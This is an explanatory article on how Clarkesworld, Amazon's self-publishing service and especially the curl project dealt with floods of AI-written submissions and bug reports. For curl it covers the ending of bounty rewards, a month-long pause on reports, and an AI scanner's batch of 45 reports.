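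Clarke disliked most of the obvious remedies. AI-text detectors were unreliable. A submission fee would have kept out writers who couldn't afford it or had no way to pay from their country. Commercial identity checks were too expensive and didn't work everywhere, so requiring them would have effectively banned whole countries. Accepting stories only from established authors would have ended the magazine's search for new ones. *Clarkesworld* reopened in March with changes to its submission system. Clarke didn't describe them in detail because he didn't want spammers to learn how to avoid them.

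Amazon took a simpler approach with its self-publishing service, limiting each account to three new titles a day in September 2023. It had also begun requiring authors to tell it, but not their readers, if a book was AI-generated. The company said it hadn't seen a spike in the number of books and that the limit would affect very few publishers.

Amazon's limit of three books a day allows more than 1,000 a year, so it doesn't hinder an honest newcomer. It also does little to stop someone who publishes two a day or has several accounts. Amazon didn't publish the number of books it received before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit reduced that number. The company had less to lose than *Clarkesworld* because it doesn't need an editor to read each book before selling it, and customers do much of the work of recognising bad ones.

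### Paying for bug reports

The best record of how language models affected a queue comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that phones, cars, televisions and other devices contain about 30 billion copies, so a security flaw in it could cause great damage. From 2019 the project paid people who reported flaws. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 the project had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws.

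Before language models, writing a plausible bug report required some knowledge of the code. In May 2025 someone reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. The report included instructions for reproducing the attack and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the report named a function that didn't exist in curl. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, said he had wasted far too much time on it.

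According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), three or four of the seven members of curl's security team dealt with each such report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Apart from Stenberg, most of the team did not work full time on curl, and some might have had only three hours a week for it.

About one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but by July 2025 the rate for the year had dropped to about one in 20. The team therefore spent 30 to 240 hours on reports for each real flaw, compared with 9 to 72 before. Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the reports were obviously AI-written "slop". People may have written other reports that were just as bad, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

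Stenberg tried several ways to reduce bad reports. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation after a bad one, but newcomers have no reputation to lose. Public shaming helped a little. Some people suggested charging reporters a fee and refunding it if they were right. Stenberg thought this would probably reduce the number of reports considerably, but would be hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

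### After the rewards ended

The flood of reports continued, and the project ended its rewards at the end of January 2026. It also moved reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move to GitHub was a mistake, and in March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

| Period | Reports | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
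|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | about 15% |
| 2025 | 181 | about 5% by early July |
| Spring 2026 | more than one a day by May | 15–16% in April |

The yearly totals come from Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 2 January 2026, and the spring totals come from two of his blog posts, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *The pressure* (2026).

Removing the money probably doesn't explain why the share of real flaws tripled, because the number of reports also doubled, and one would expect fewer reports without a reward. In early February, Stenberg had said that the early data suggested the removal might not make much difference. When he asked other projects in April, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same change, and they can't all have ended a reward scheme at the same time. At a conference that winter, someone from a project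 that had never offered rewards had described a 600% increase in reports.

Better AI tools are the more likely explanation. Almost every report in April showed signs of AI, but most now described something real. The models had become good at writing a short program that triggers the reported flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work. The team can run such a program to check whether the reporter is right, however the report is worded. Ending the rewards may also have driven away some people who were guessing for money, but nobody can separate the two effects.

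The better reports took more time than the bad ones. The team could close a false report once someone had disproved it, but for a real flaw they had to fix the code, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on these reports, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

### A closed month and an open tracker

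In July 2026 the project stopped accepting security reports for a month. One person emailed Stenberg anyway, and he ignored the email. The pause treated newcomers and experts alike and took no effort to run, but a serious flaw could have gone unreported. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that he would be surprised if the break had helped attackers, though he couldn't yet be sure.

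Stenberg expected a month's worth of delayed reports in August, but they didn't come. The project received seven reports in the first week, one of which identified a real but minor flaw, according to *Daniel's week* of 8 August. That was about the same rate as in the spring. A week later he described the rate as rather low and mentioned one old-fashioned slop report, whose sender he had banned. Perhaps people who could produce a report in minutes had sent it to another project instead. Other security teams that Stenberg belonged to had seen little slowdown in July.

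The relief was brief. From 26 October, the project asked people to report minor and moderate flaws openly on GitHub, and kept HackerOne for serious ones. Over 90% of reports in recent years had been less than serious, so volunteers outside the team could now help with most of the work. Newcomers can still report anything. The change puts users at greater risk, because attackers can read about a flaw for a few weeks before a corrected version comes out. Stenberg called it a survival strategy and did not expect the flood of reports to end.

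By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, Stenberg wrote in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, as many as the reward scheme had found between 2019 and mid-2025. Some people urged him to ignore anything AI had written. He replied that slop had practically disappeared since the spring and that ignoring real flaws would leave users unsafe. A researcher at Anthropic, using the company's automated scanner, found and reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

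The scanner's next batch of reports shows how hard the sorting has become. On 5 November, at the curl project's request, it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers accepted five of them as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 described something worth fixing, but mostly problems that no user had ever run into.

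Stenberg also complained that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, and said that a good reporter still begins with a short paragraph in their own words. Eleven bugs from the November batch were still waiting when he wrote. He was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.
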